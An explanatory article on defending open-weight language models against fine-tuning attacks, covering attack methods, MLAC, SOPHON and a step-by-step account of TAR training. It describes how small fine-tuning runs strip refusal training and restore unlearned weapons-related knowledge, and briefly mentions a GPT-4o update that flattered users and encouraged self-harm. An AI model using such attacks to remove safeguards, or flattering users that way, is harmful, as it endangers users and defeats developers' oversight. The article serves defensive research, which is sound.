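# Training open-weight models against simulated fine-tuning attacks

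## What the defender has to achieve

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) are available for anyone to download, run and change. Developers who release an open-weight language model usually train it beforehand to refuse harmful requests, and some also try to remove dangerous knowledge from it, for example about biological weapons. These safeguards are changes to the weights, so anyone who has the weights can undo them, often with a short round of further training, called fine-tuning. Since 2022, researchers have been developing a countermeasure in which the developer simulates such attacks before release, examines the attacked model, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack achieves less.

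The defense has to be in the weights because little else can protect an open-weight model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter requests, ban users and withdraw a faulty version. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that anyone running an open-weight model can switch the filters off, and that nobody can recall the copies. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month.

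### How a fine-tuning attack works

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. Write $\theta$ for all the weights together, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, here in the notation of Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*:

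$$L(x;\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

A token adds about 0.1 to this sum if the model assigned it probability 0.9, and 4.6 if the model assigned it probability 0.01. Low loss therefore means that the model assigned the text high probability.

The standard way to lower the loss is gradient descent. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ records, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew, and each training step moves all the weights slightly in the opposite direction:

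$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the step size. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples, and an optimiser such as AdamW rescales each weight's update. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model, using a much smaller set of text. It can update every weight (full-parameter fine-tuning) or train only small low-rank matrices added to the weights (LoRA), which takes less memory and compute.

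An attacker can use ordinary fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with answers that comply, and needs very few pairs. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples left Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, complying with more than 70% of harmful requests in each of three test sets.

### Why refusal training and unlearning give way

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, refuses to explain how to rob a bank. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it for 200 LoRA steps on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and it began to list the stages of a robbery. Alpaca is not a dataset about robbery, so the substance of that answer must already have been in the model. After the same amount of training on mathematical word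 problems, the model still refused.

To see what had changed inside the models, they fitted linear probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations) to tell harmful from harmless requests in eight chat models. They then applied the same probes, without refitting, to 138 fine-tuned versions, 84 of which had become more compliant with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points. At the last token of the request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer begins, however, the probe readings for harmful requests had shifted toward the harmless side. Probes can't show how a model uses the information in its activations, so the mechanism is still partly unknown. But the result is consistent with the view that refusal is a thin layer of behaviour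 on top of abilities that stay intact.

Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself, using a forget set (text on the knowledge to be blocked) and a retain set (text on the knowledge to be kept). RMU, a widely used method, disturbs the model's internal activations on the forget set and holds them steady on the retain set. It appears to work until the model is attacked. On Llama-3.1-8B, Ataee and Triantafillou found that RMU cut average accuracy on biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge, from 57% to 29%, while accuracy on general questions fell by one point. A modest amount of fine-tuning then restored 27 points, nearly all of the loss on WMDP. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the defense TAR, reports a similar recovery on an earlier Llama model. Accuracy on the biology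 questions rose from 31.2% to an average of 64.9% across 26 attacks, compared with 70.5% for a model without any safeguard.

When fine-tuning restores unlearned knowledge, the attacker may have taught the model the material again or exposed knowledge it still had. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) separates these explanations by unlearning a body of facts, fine-tuning on 80% of it, and testing the model on the other 20%, chosen to overlap as little as possible with the rest. On cybersecurity questions, a model treated with RMU and an additional robustness technique scored 28.0% before fine-tuning and 50.5% after. The model recovered facts the attacker had never supplied, so the unlearning had hidden them rather than removed them. The result depends on the method, since another combination of techniques in the same paper limited the rise on biology questions to 3.6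 points.

### The order of play

The defender acts once, before release, and cannot respond to what the attacker does afterwards. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who receives the finished weights and then chooses the data, the training objective, the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the number of steps. If one choice fails, the attacker can go back to the original download and try another.

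No safeguard in the weights could stop an attacker with unlimited resources, who could train a new model from scratch. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore assume a limited attacker, such as one restricted to 500 steps of fine-tuning, and exclude anyone able to use a significant fraction of the original training compute. They also exclude attacks that change only the prompt. Within these limits, the defender aims to make the attack require a lot of resources, though how many is disputed. Casper and colleagues put the best resistance confirmed by outside testers at several hundred steps, compared with dozens for ordinary refusal training and unlearning. They add that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor measure of security, unless the attacker also struggles to find suitable data.

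The attacker also needs the model to remain capable, since a model that agrees to everything but can't write a coherent paragraph is useless to them. Zloczower and colleagues observe that the defender can therefore succeed either by keeping the attacked model from becoming harmful or by making its general ability collapse as it becomes harmful.

### The problem as a two-level optimisation

Tamirisa and colleagues write the defender's task as follows:

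$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}} \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack} \sim \mathcal{A}} \left[ L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta); D_{\text{TR}}) \right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_{\text{retain}})$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights that the defender will release, and $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of simulated attackers, each with its own data, optimiser, learning rate and number of steps. When one of them starts from $\theta$, the resulting weights are $\text{attack}(\theta)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over attacks drawn from $\mathcal{A}$. The tamper-resistance loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model is still safe on the data $D_{\text{TR}}$, which for dangerous knowledge is the forget set. The retain loss $L_{\text{retain}}$ measures damage to the released model's ordinary abilities on the retain set $D_{\text{retain}}$, before any attack. The coefficients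 $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ set how much ordinary ability the defender will give up for resistance.

The problem has two levels because $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is itself the product of training. In the simplest case the simulated attacker runs $K$ steps of gradient descent on its own loss:

$$\theta_0 = \theta, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{attack}}(\theta_k), \qquad \text{attack}(\theta) = \theta_K$$

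These steps form the inner loop, and $K$ is the training horizon. The defender's own updates form the outer loop. After each simulated attack, the defender measures the loss at $\theta_K$ but can change only $\theta_0$, so the update requires the gradient of that loss with respect to $\theta_0$, called the meta-gradient.

This objective is a proxy for a goal the defender cannot optimise directly. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which presents the PATCHER defense, states that goal more plainly, as finding the weights for which the attacked model complies with the fewest harmful requests, provided that usefulness stays above a fixed floor $u$. A count of harmful answers has no usable gradient, so the defender has to use a smooth loss instead. The formula of Tamirisa and colleagues also replaces the floor with a weighted penalty, which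 does not guarantee that usefulness stays above any particular level.

Averaging over $\mathcal{A}$ is a further compromise. If nine out of ten simulated attacks fail and the tenth succeeds completely, the average looks good, but a real attacker will use the tenth. The real attack may also be unlike any in $\mathcal{A}$.

### Meta-learning, turned around

The two-loop structure comes from meta-learning, in which a model trains on many tasks so that it can pick up a new one from a few examples. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed the version from which these defenses descend, MAML. Their example of a task is learning to recognise a Segway from one or a few pictures. MAML draws a batch of tasks $T_i$ and takes a trial step of gradient descent on each:

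$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_{T_i}(\theta)$$

It then tests each adapted model on fresh examples from the same task and changes the starting point so that the total loss after adaptation falls:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_{T_i}(\theta_i')$$

The outer loop uses the second learning rate, $\beta$. Training produces weights that may do poorly on every task before fine-tuning but do well after a step or two. Finn and colleagues describe the result as a model trained "to be easy to fine-tune".

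The defender wants a starting point from which training on harmful tasks fails, the reverse of what MAML looks for. Both loops in MAML lower the same kind of loss, but in the defense the inner loop lowers the attacker's loss while the outer loop works against it. The retain loss also has to keep the model useful.

The reversed problem is also harder. Take a model with a single weight and an attacker whose loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - a)^2$, a smooth bowl with its lowest point at $a$. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance to $a$, so doubling the starting distance adds only about seven steps to the attack. Distance alone gives almost no protection, so the defender has to find a region where the slope leads the attacker in the wrong direction or vanishes. Such regions may exist, because the loss of a large network is far less regular than a bowl.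 Zloczower and colleagues sketch one possibility, a nearly flat stretch on which the attack makes little progress at first. They also note that an attacker who keeps going may reach the edge of this stretch, where the loss starts to fall again.

### What to measure

Dangerous knowledge is usually measured with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so guessing scores 25%. (Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions; Tamirisa and colleagues used a version with 3,668.) The questions cover knowledge that borders on the dangerous kind or leads up to it, so that the benchmark doesn't publish anything hazardous. Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that the model probably lacks what a malicious user would need. A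 high score is less conclusive, because a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan. The defender wants accuracy near 25% both before and after the attack.

Experimenters have to test the model's ordinary ability separately, commonly with MMLU, a set of four-choice questions on 57 subjects. They often leave out the subjects closest to the blocked knowledge, such as virology, where some loss is hard to avoid.

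Refusal is measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests the model complies with. The rate depends on how answers are judged and which prompts are used. In the PATCHER experiments, a language model scored each answer for harmfulness, and only answers with the highest score counted as successes. Cao and colleagues had two language models sort answers into refusals, deflections, compliance and incoherent text, and counted only compliance. Tamirisa and colleagues used prompts designed to get around refusals. An ASR of 40% in one paper is therefore not equivalent to 40% in another, and comparisons are safest within a single experiment.

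None of these figures means much alone. Compare a model whose weights someone has overwritten with random noise and the Llama model that Ataee and Triantafillou treated with RMU:

| Model | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack | MMLU before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten with noise | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after RMU | 29% | 57% | 65% |

The first model scores best on resistance alone, and its ASR would also be zero because gibberish doesn't comply with any request, but the model is useless. Ataee and Triantafillou got a similar result in practice with gradient ascent, which runs gradient descent backwards on the forget set to increase the loss. The resulting model regained at most 1.2 points when they tried to restore the knowledge. But its accuracy on general questions had already fallen from 65.7% to 26.8%, so it barely worked even before the attack.

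General ability also matters after the attack, because it determines whether the attacker has gained anything. In one run by Zloczower and colleagues, the attack made a defended Qwen3-8B more harmful but lowered its average score on four general tests from 0.455 to 0.255. Counting only harmful answers would have overstated the attacker's success. The researchers also run every attack on an undefended copy of the same model, because an attack that fails on both can't be used to judge the defense.

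## The first attempts, on small models

Researchers trained models to hide information from an opponent several years before anyone tried to make the hiding survive further training. Edwards and Storkey (2015) did this for fairness and privacy in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*. In one experiment, a neural network predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the prediction should not depend on the person's gender. Deleting the gender column isn't enough, because other columns correlate with it.

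Their network has an encoder, which turns each record $X$ into a list of numbers $R$, called a representation, and a predictor, which uses $R$ to estimate the target $Y$ (here, income). A separate network, the adversary, learns to guess the sensitive attribute $S$ from $R$, and the encoder learns to make it fail:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \big[\, \gamma\, E(R,Y) + \beta\, D(R,S) + \alpha\, C(R,X) \,\big]$$

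$\phi$ is the adversary's weights, $\theta$ is all other weights, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the importance of each term. $D$ is high when the adversary guesses well, $E$ is the error in predicting $Y$, and $C$ is the error in reconstructing the record from $R$. Without $C$ and $E$, the encoder could defeat the adversary by producing the same numbers for everyone. The two sides take turns, one gradient step each. This technique, adversarial censoring, gave a better balance of accuracy and equal treatment on the census data than an earlier method.

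The adversary works only on the encoder's output, but someone who has downloaded the model can also change the encoder's weights. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, tried this stronger attack on a network that classifies photographs of 500 people by gender. They censored the network so that it would not reveal who was in a photograph, then fine-tuned it on a small set of photographs to identify the people.

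Censoring the last layer did not stop attackers. At the mildest setting, a model built on the third layer of the censored network still beat one trained from scratch by 7.4 percentage points. Censoring the first layer at a medium setting removed the advantage, whichever layer the attackers built on, but lowered the network's accuracy at predicting gender by 4.5 points. At the strongest setting, that accuracy fell by 45 points and was no better than chance. Song and Shmatikov suspect that the early layers learn general features that both tasks need, so a defender can't always remove one ability and keep the other.

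### Task blocking

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023, first posted in 2022) defines a problem called task blocking, which takes later fine-tuning into account. The defender wants to release a model that remains good at a desired task but is hard to adapt to a harmful one. The attacker can choose any adaptation procedure $f$ from a set $\mathcal{F}$, such as fine-tuning with various learning rates and batch sizes, and keeps whichever gives the best result.

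They define two kinds of cost. The first applies when the attacker has little data. Let $D_n$ be $n$ examples of the harmful task, $\mathcal{M}$ a performance score such as accuracy, and $\theta^r$ the weights of a randomly initialised model, which has learned nothing yet. The benefit of starting from the released weights $\theta$ is then:

$$\mathcal{E}^n_{\text{data}}(\theta) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta^r, D_n)\big)$$

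Suppose that, with 100 examples, the best attack on the released model reaches 80% accuracy and the best attempt from random weights reaches 65%. Starting from the released model gains the attacker 15 percentage points. The defense succeeds if this gain, averaged over different numbers of examples $n$, is zero or less, because the attacker then does no better on average than by training from scratch.

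With plenty of data, even a random model may learn the task, and the released model mainly saves computation. The second measure therefore fixes a target performance $p$ and compares the compute needed to reach it:

$$\mathcal{E}^p_{\text{compute}}(\theta) = \mathcal{C}(\mathcal{F}, \theta^r, p) - \mathcal{C}(\mathcal{F}, \theta, p)$$

$\mathcal{C}$ can count training steps, arithmetic operations or hours. Henderson and colleagues defined this measure but tested only the first.

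Both measures are relative, so a model passes if downloading it gives the attacker no advantage over training from scratch, even if the attack succeeds. If the harmful task is easy enough to learn from scratch, a model can pass while offering no protection.

### The MLAC algorithm

Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), combines the adversary of Edwards and Storkey with the two loops of MAML. The model consists of a feature extractor with weights $\theta$ and a small output layer, or head, for the desired task, $w_d$. The defender also creates a head for the harmful task, $w_h$, and a learning rate for the simulated attacker, $\alpha_h$. Each round of training then goes as follows:

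1. The defender draws an adaptation procedure, such as $K$ steps of the Adam optimiser.
2. The defender draws a batch of desired-task data, $K$ batches of harmful-task data for the attack, and a further harmful-task batch for judging the result.
3. The simulated attacker fine-tunes the feature extractor and $w_h$ on the $K$ attack batches, using the learning rate $\alpha_h$. The defender keeps the model from every step $k$, not just the last.
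4. The defender computes the harmful-task loss $\ell^h_k$ of each of these models on the further batch, and the desired-task loss $\ell^d$ of the model before the attack.
5. The defender updates the starting weights to lower the desired-task loss and raise the average harmful-task loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \Big( \ell^d - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \ell^h_k \Big)$$

6. The defender updates the attacker's head and learning rate in the opposite direction, to lower the harmful-task loss:

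$$(w_h, \alpha_h) \leftarrow (w_h, \alpha_h) - \eta_h\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \nabla_{(w_h, \alpha_h)}\, \ell^h_k$$

7. The defender updates the desired-task head $w_d$ to lower $\ell^d$.

The sixth step keeps the simulated attacker competent, because an attack with a poor head or learning rate would fail by itself and the defender would learn little from it. Since the attacker's settings improve throughout training, the feature extractor has to resist an attacker adapted to its current weights. If $K$ is zero, the attacker does no fine-tuning, and the procedure reduces to ordinary adversarial censoring.

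Raising the loss on a harmful task with only two possible answers doesn't necessarily remove the model's ability to do the task. A model that labels every man a woman and every woman a man has a very high loss, but anyone who reverses its answers gets a perfect classifier. Henderson and colleagues address this with a calibration step. Before computing each $\ell^h_k$, they fit a small matrix $W$, with entries between −1 and 1, that recombines the model's output scores to predict the correct labels as well as possible. If the model has only swapped the labels, $W$ swaps them back and the loss is low again, so the defender can keep the loss high only by making the outputs uninformative.

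### Blocking gender in short biographies

The researchers tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labelled with each person's occupation and gender. Identifying occupation was the desired task, and identifying gender was the task to block. In the original texts, a randomly initialized model could learn to identify gender with more than 90% accuracy from 10 examples, so pretraining gave almost no advantage for a defense to remove. The researchers therefore replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their".

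After 50,000 rounds of MLAC training, the researchers attacked the model. Each attack was a search over 50 fine-tuning runs that varied the learning rate, the batch size, the maximum number of steps and which layers stayed frozen. They repeated the search six times with different random seeds and data samples. To favour the attacker, they chose the settings using the full evaluation set, even when the attacker had only a few examples to train on.

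At every amount of data tested, the attacked MLAC model did about as well on gender as a randomly initialised one, which meets the success criterion. Ordinary adversarial censoring had no visible effect on the attacked model's performance. The deciding factor was the depth of the inner loop, and simulated attacks of 16 steps were enough to bring performance close to that of a randomly initialised model, although the real attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps. Calibration helped only modestly on average.

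The inner-depth result is the most important one in the paper because it suggests that a defender can simulate a short attack and still resist one 60 times longer. But the evidence comes from only one tiny model and one two-way classification task, and the attacker's data came from the same dataset as the defender's. Henderson and colleagues left related datasets and attacks that train small added modules to future work. They found that the blocked model learned occupations from a few examples better than BERT-tiny did, but MLAC had already trained it on occupations, so it remained unclear whether the model could still learn other harmless tasks.

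### SOPHON: image classifiers and diffusion models

*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to larger networks that classify or generate images, the largest classifier having 54 million weights. The defender starts with a model that performs well in an original domain, such as one set of photographs, and wants to stop anyone from fine-tuning it for a restricted domain. Earlier work on "non-transferable learning" had lowered a model's accuracy in the restricted domain without considering fine-tuning, and it failed much as adversarial censoring had. In *SOPHON*'s tests, an ordinary fine-tuning attack raised such a model's accuracy from 10.3% to 84.4%.

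MLAC combines the two goals in a single update, whereas SOPHON alternates between them. In the suppression phase, the defender simulates attacks of $K = 50$ steps with the Adam optimiser. The learning rate ranges from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$ and the batch size from 50 to 250, and the simulated attacker may keep or reset the last layer. The defender adds up the losses of the attacked models at every step and uses the sum to update the original weights. In the restoration phase, the defender trains the model normally on the original domain. By default, each iteration consists of one update of each kind, and training takes 800 iterations. To save computation, Deng and colleagues use a first-order approximation, which ignores how the attack depends on its starting point.

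They also changed the loss. Raising the ordinary cross-entropy loss is unstable because its gradient grows as the model gets worse, and some of their runs broke down numerically. They wanted losses with gradients that fade as the defender approaches the goal. For a classifier with $C$ classes that gives class $j$ the probability $\hat{y}_j$, they propose two, both of which the defender minimises:

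$$L_{\text{ICE}} = -\log(1 - \hat{y}_{\text{correct}}), \qquad L_{\text{KLU}} = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} \log(C\,\hat{y}_j)$$

One loss, inverse cross-entropy, pushes the probability of the correct class toward zero. It requires labels and blocks only the task they define, such as recognising race in photographs of faces. The other, the uniform loss, pushes the probability of each of the $C$ classes toward $1/C$, making them equally likely. It needs only the images and suppresses every classification of them.

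A diffusion model generates an image by repeatedly estimating the noise in a picture and removing it. For these models, the defender minimises the squared size of the noise estimate on restricted images, because a model that estimates no noise removes none and leaves the picture noisy.

In the main classification test, the researchers trained a network called CAFormer on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, with CIFAR-10, another ten-class set on which guessing scores 10%, as the restricted task. After 20 passes through the attacker's data (5,000 steps), the unprotected model reached about 85% on CIFAR-10 and a model trained from scratch reached 62.7%. The protected model reached between 10.4% and 15.2%, depending on which layers the attacker reset and trained. Its accuracy on ImageNette fell from 99.6% to 96.2%.

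The diffusion model was trained on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images, and the restricted domain was photographs of celebrities' faces. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning, the protected model's error on faces was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch. The unprotected model had reached 0.457 after a single epoch.

### What other optimisers and longer attacks did

The attacker in the main test used an optimiser called Momentum. Deng and colleagues repeated the attack on CAFormer with four others, and the results were much less favourable to the defense:

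| Optimiser | From scratch, 20 epochs | Protected model, 10 epochs | Protected model, 20 epochs | Protected model, 30 epochs more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2% | 10.2% | 10.6% | – |
| Nesterov | 62.6% | 10.1% | 10.4% | – |
| Adagrad | 64.2% | 9.9% | 22.2% | 49.8% |
| Adadelta | 64.4% | 17.6% | 56.4% | 78.8% |
| Adam | 63.5% | 10.0% | 50.2% | 75.6% |

The simulated attacker had used Adam, so an unfamiliar optimiser can't explain the result in the Adam row. The attack made no progress for 10 epochs (2,500 steps). By the end, the protected model scored higher on CIFAR-10 than a model trained from scratch, but still below the 89.9% that the unprotected model reached in 20 epochs.

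The defense failed on Henderson and colleagues' data measure, because an attacker who trains for long enough ends up better off starting from the downloaded model than training from scratch on the same data. It did well on their compute measure. Training from scratch with Adadelta took 5 epochs to reach 59.7%, and the protected model had not reached that after 20. Deng and colleagues estimate that the defense increases the attacker's effort roughly tenfold, which is still little compute for models of this size.

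Attack results also varied widely between runs, and an attacker needs only one run to succeed. The final Adagrad figure of 49.8% is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 32 points, which suggests that some runs recovered almost fully while others barely recovered.

Another result in SOPHON suggests that the defense left some information in place. At the two lowest learning rates tested, the protected model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 10% to about 1%. Random guessing among ten equally common classes would score 10%, so a model that scores 1% must still have information about which answer is correct. This is a milder form of the label-flipping problem, and SOPHON has no calibration step to deal with it.

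### The same methods on Llama-3-8B

Neither method applies directly to a language model that writes text, so Tamirisa and colleagues adapted both as baselines for TAR. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried to block the knowledge that WMDP tests. Henderson and colleagues' standard is much stricter in this setting. A randomly initialized classifier can learn CIFAR-10 fairly well from the attacker's data, but a randomly initialized language model trained on a modest set of biology texts would almost certainly still score at chance, which is 25% on WMDP.

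For MLAC, they made the outer loop raise the cross-entropy loss of the attacked model. Training diverged across a variety of settings, so they capped the loss at the logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 11.8, which is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. For SOPHON, they kept the alternating phases and the inverse cross-entropy loss. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the last column averaged over their fine-tuning attacks:

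| Blocked subject | Model | MMLU before attack | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | No defense | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| | Adapted MLAC | 49.1 | 31.2 | 50.6 |
| | Adapted SOPHON | 27.2 | 24.0 | 28.3 |
| Chemistry | No defense | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| | Adapted MLAC | 47.8 | 29.9 | 33.6 |
| | Adapted SOPHON | 23.3 | 26.2 | 26.1 |
| Cybersecurity | No defense | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
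| | Adapted MLAC | 36.0 | 26.6 | 35.1 |
| | Adapted SOPHON | 24.4 | 24.6 | 30.4 |

SOPHON's low WMDP scores after the attacks are weak evidence of resistance, because its MMLU scores show that the model was close to guessing on everything before the attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues report that heavy tuning didn't help. MLAC lowered the model's MMLU score by 18 points but left it working, and its resistance was uneven. The attacks recovered less than four points on chemistry. On biology, they recovered about half of what the defense had removed.

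These are baselines built by the developers of a competing method, so some of the failure may come from the adaptation. But there are also reasons to expect problems with the methods themselves. MLAC had to preserve one skill, naming occupations, and could train on labelled examples of it. SOPHON had to preserve the ability to classify photographs into ten classes. A language model's ordinary abilities are far too broad for any retain set to cover as fully, so the outer loop can damage many things that the retain loss doesn't measure. MLAC's calibration doesn't scale either. With two classes, $W$ has four entries, but with Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens it would have more than 16 billion, about twice as many as the model has weights.

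## Training a language model with TAR, step by step

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) keeps the inner and outer loops of MLAC and SOPHON, but its developers designed it for language models from the start. The defender first installs an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't have to survive fine-tuning, and then trains the safeguarded model against simulated attacks. The second phase is a form of adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while they train it, usually with manipulated inputs. In an October 2024 talk, Mantas Mazeika, one of TAR's developers, described it as adversarial training in which "the adversary can optimize the parameters instead of the inputs".

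The researchers made four protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Three block knowledge of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and the fourth is meant to keep refusing harmful requests. In February 2025 they published revised results, after an outside evaluation by Qi, Wei and colleagues helped expose errors in the first release.

### The training text

The defender needs text for the simulated attackers to train on, text for judging the attacked model, and text for preserving ordinary abilities. For the biology model, Tamirisa and colleagues used another language model to sort passages from the Pile, a large public text collection, by whether they dealt with cellular biology. They put the 7,558 cellular biology passages in the forget set, along with 54,258 passages from Camel, a separate biology dataset. The other 42,426 Pile passages went into the retain set, together with Magpie-Align,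 a collection of instructions and answers. The cybersecurity forget set consisted of about 18,000 write-ups of hacking competitions, and the chemistry forget set was a private collection of hazardous material.

The sorting question for biology was about cells rather than weapons. The defender blocks the whole field, hoping to block the dangerous part with it, so the model loses some ordinary biological knowledge by design. The published ability scores don't show that loss because they leave out the MMLU subjects related to the blocked field.

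The researchers gave 80% of each forget set to the simulated attackers and kept 20% for judging the attacked models. Earlier work on first-order meta-learning had found that performance suffers if the two loops don't use separate batches.

### Phase one: Random Mapping

Llama-3-8B processes each token in 32 layers. Between layers, it represents the token as a list of 4,096 numbers, called the hidden state. Each layer adds a number to each entry in the list. These additions depend partly on earlier tokens, so the word "culture" ends up with different hidden states in a passage about opera and a passage about bacteria.

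Random Mapping, the initial safeguard for the three knowledge models, trains the network to replace these hidden states with noise whenever it processes text from the forget set. A hash function (a fixed rule that turns any input into an arbitrary-looking number) picks a random vector for each token, and the same token always gets the same vector. Write $h_\theta(x)$ for the hidden states of a passage $x$ and $r(x)$ for the random vectors that belong to its tokens. The defender minimises:

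$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{TR}}}\left[\,1 - \left|\frac{h_\theta(x)\cdot r(x)}{\|h_\theta(x)\|\;\|r(x)\|}\right|\,\right] + L_{\text{LM}}(\theta; D_{\text{retain}})$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, −1 if they point in opposite directions, and 0 if they are at right angles. Two unrelated vectors with 4,096 entries are almost always nearly at right angles, so the first term starts near 1. The term would reach 0 if every hidden state, in every layer, pointed the same way as its random vector. The direction of a hidden state would then depend almost entirely on the current token and contain almost no information about the rest of the passage. The second term, $L_{\text{LM}}$, is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the retain set, and it keeps the model able to predict other text.

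Fine-tuning undoes Random Mapping about as easily as it undoes RMU. That doesn't matter, because the second phase only needs to start from a model that already fails on the forget set. Training the refusal model doesn't include Random Mapping, because Meta had already trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse.

### Phase two: one outer step in full

Suppose that the defender is training the biology model, has completed 299 of the 750 planned updates, and holds the weights $\theta$.

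For the 300th update, the defender draws a batch $x_{\text{TR}}$ from the 20% of the forget set that the attackers never train on. The defender also draws one of six simulated attackers, which differ in their data and learning rate. Suppose this attacker trains on the Camel passages with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. It starts from $\theta_0 = \theta$ with a fresh AdamW optimiser and updates all the weights for $K = 64$ steps, using 64 passages at each step. By the end, it has gone through 4,096 passages and its weights are $\theta_{64}$.

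During the attack, the defender repeatedly measures the tamper-resistance loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ of the current attacked weights on $x_{\text{TR}}$. In the researchers' example, this happens every fourth step, for a total of 16 measurements. Using the same batch each time reduces noise. For dangerous knowledge, the loss is lowest when the attacked model gives every possible next token the same probability. This target worked better than raising the attacker's loss.

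TAR's pseudocode specifies several separate attacks before each update, which would take far too long with eight billion weights. The researchers therefore treat a single run as many attacks of different lengths, one that stops after 4 steps, one that stops after 8, and so on. These attacks share their data and learning rate, so each update reflects only one kind of attacker. But they cover the whole run, so a defense that held only for the first few steps would still have a high loss.

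At each measurement, the defender computes the gradient of $L_{\text{TR}}$ and adds it to an average:

$$g_{\text{TR}} = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{j=1}^{16} \nabla L_{\text{TR}}(\theta_{4j};\, x_{\text{TR}})$$

These gradients describe how the loss would change if the attacked weights moved. The defender applies them to the starting weights anyway, which is the first-order approximation that SOPHON also uses. The defender then discards the attacked model and goes back to $\theta$.

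Next, the defender draws a batch from the retain set and computes the gradient $g_{\text{retain}}$ of the retain loss:

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_{\text{retain}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\Big[\, L_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \big\| h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_{G_0}}(x) \big\|_2^2 \,\Big]$$

Here $\theta_{G_0}$ is the model after phase one. (The pseudocode uses the original model's hidden states instead.) The first term is again the cross-entropy loss. The second is the squared distance between the old and new hidden states, which compares thousands of numbers for each token. It rises when the model's internal processing drifts, even if its predictions on these passages haven't changed yet. In Tamirisa and colleagues' experiments, this term helped preserve general ability.

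Because the retain loss applies only before the attack, nothing in the objective requires the attacked model to stay useful.

Finally, the defender combines the two gradients and updates the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(\lambda_{\text{TR}}\, g_{\text{TR}} + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, g_{\text{retain}}\big)$$

For the biology model, $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ is 4 and $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ is 1. To see what this does, take a single weight for which $g_{\text{TR}}$ is 0.1 and $g_{\text{retain}}$ is −0.2, so that lowering the weight would help resistance and hurt ordinary ability. The combined gradient is $4 \times 0.1 - 0.2 = 0.2$, and the weight goes down. If $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ were 1, the sum would be −0.1 and the weight would go up. (In practice the optimiser also rescales the result.)

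The 301st update starts from the new weights with a new attacker. Over all of phase two, the defender runs 48,000 steps of simulated attack.

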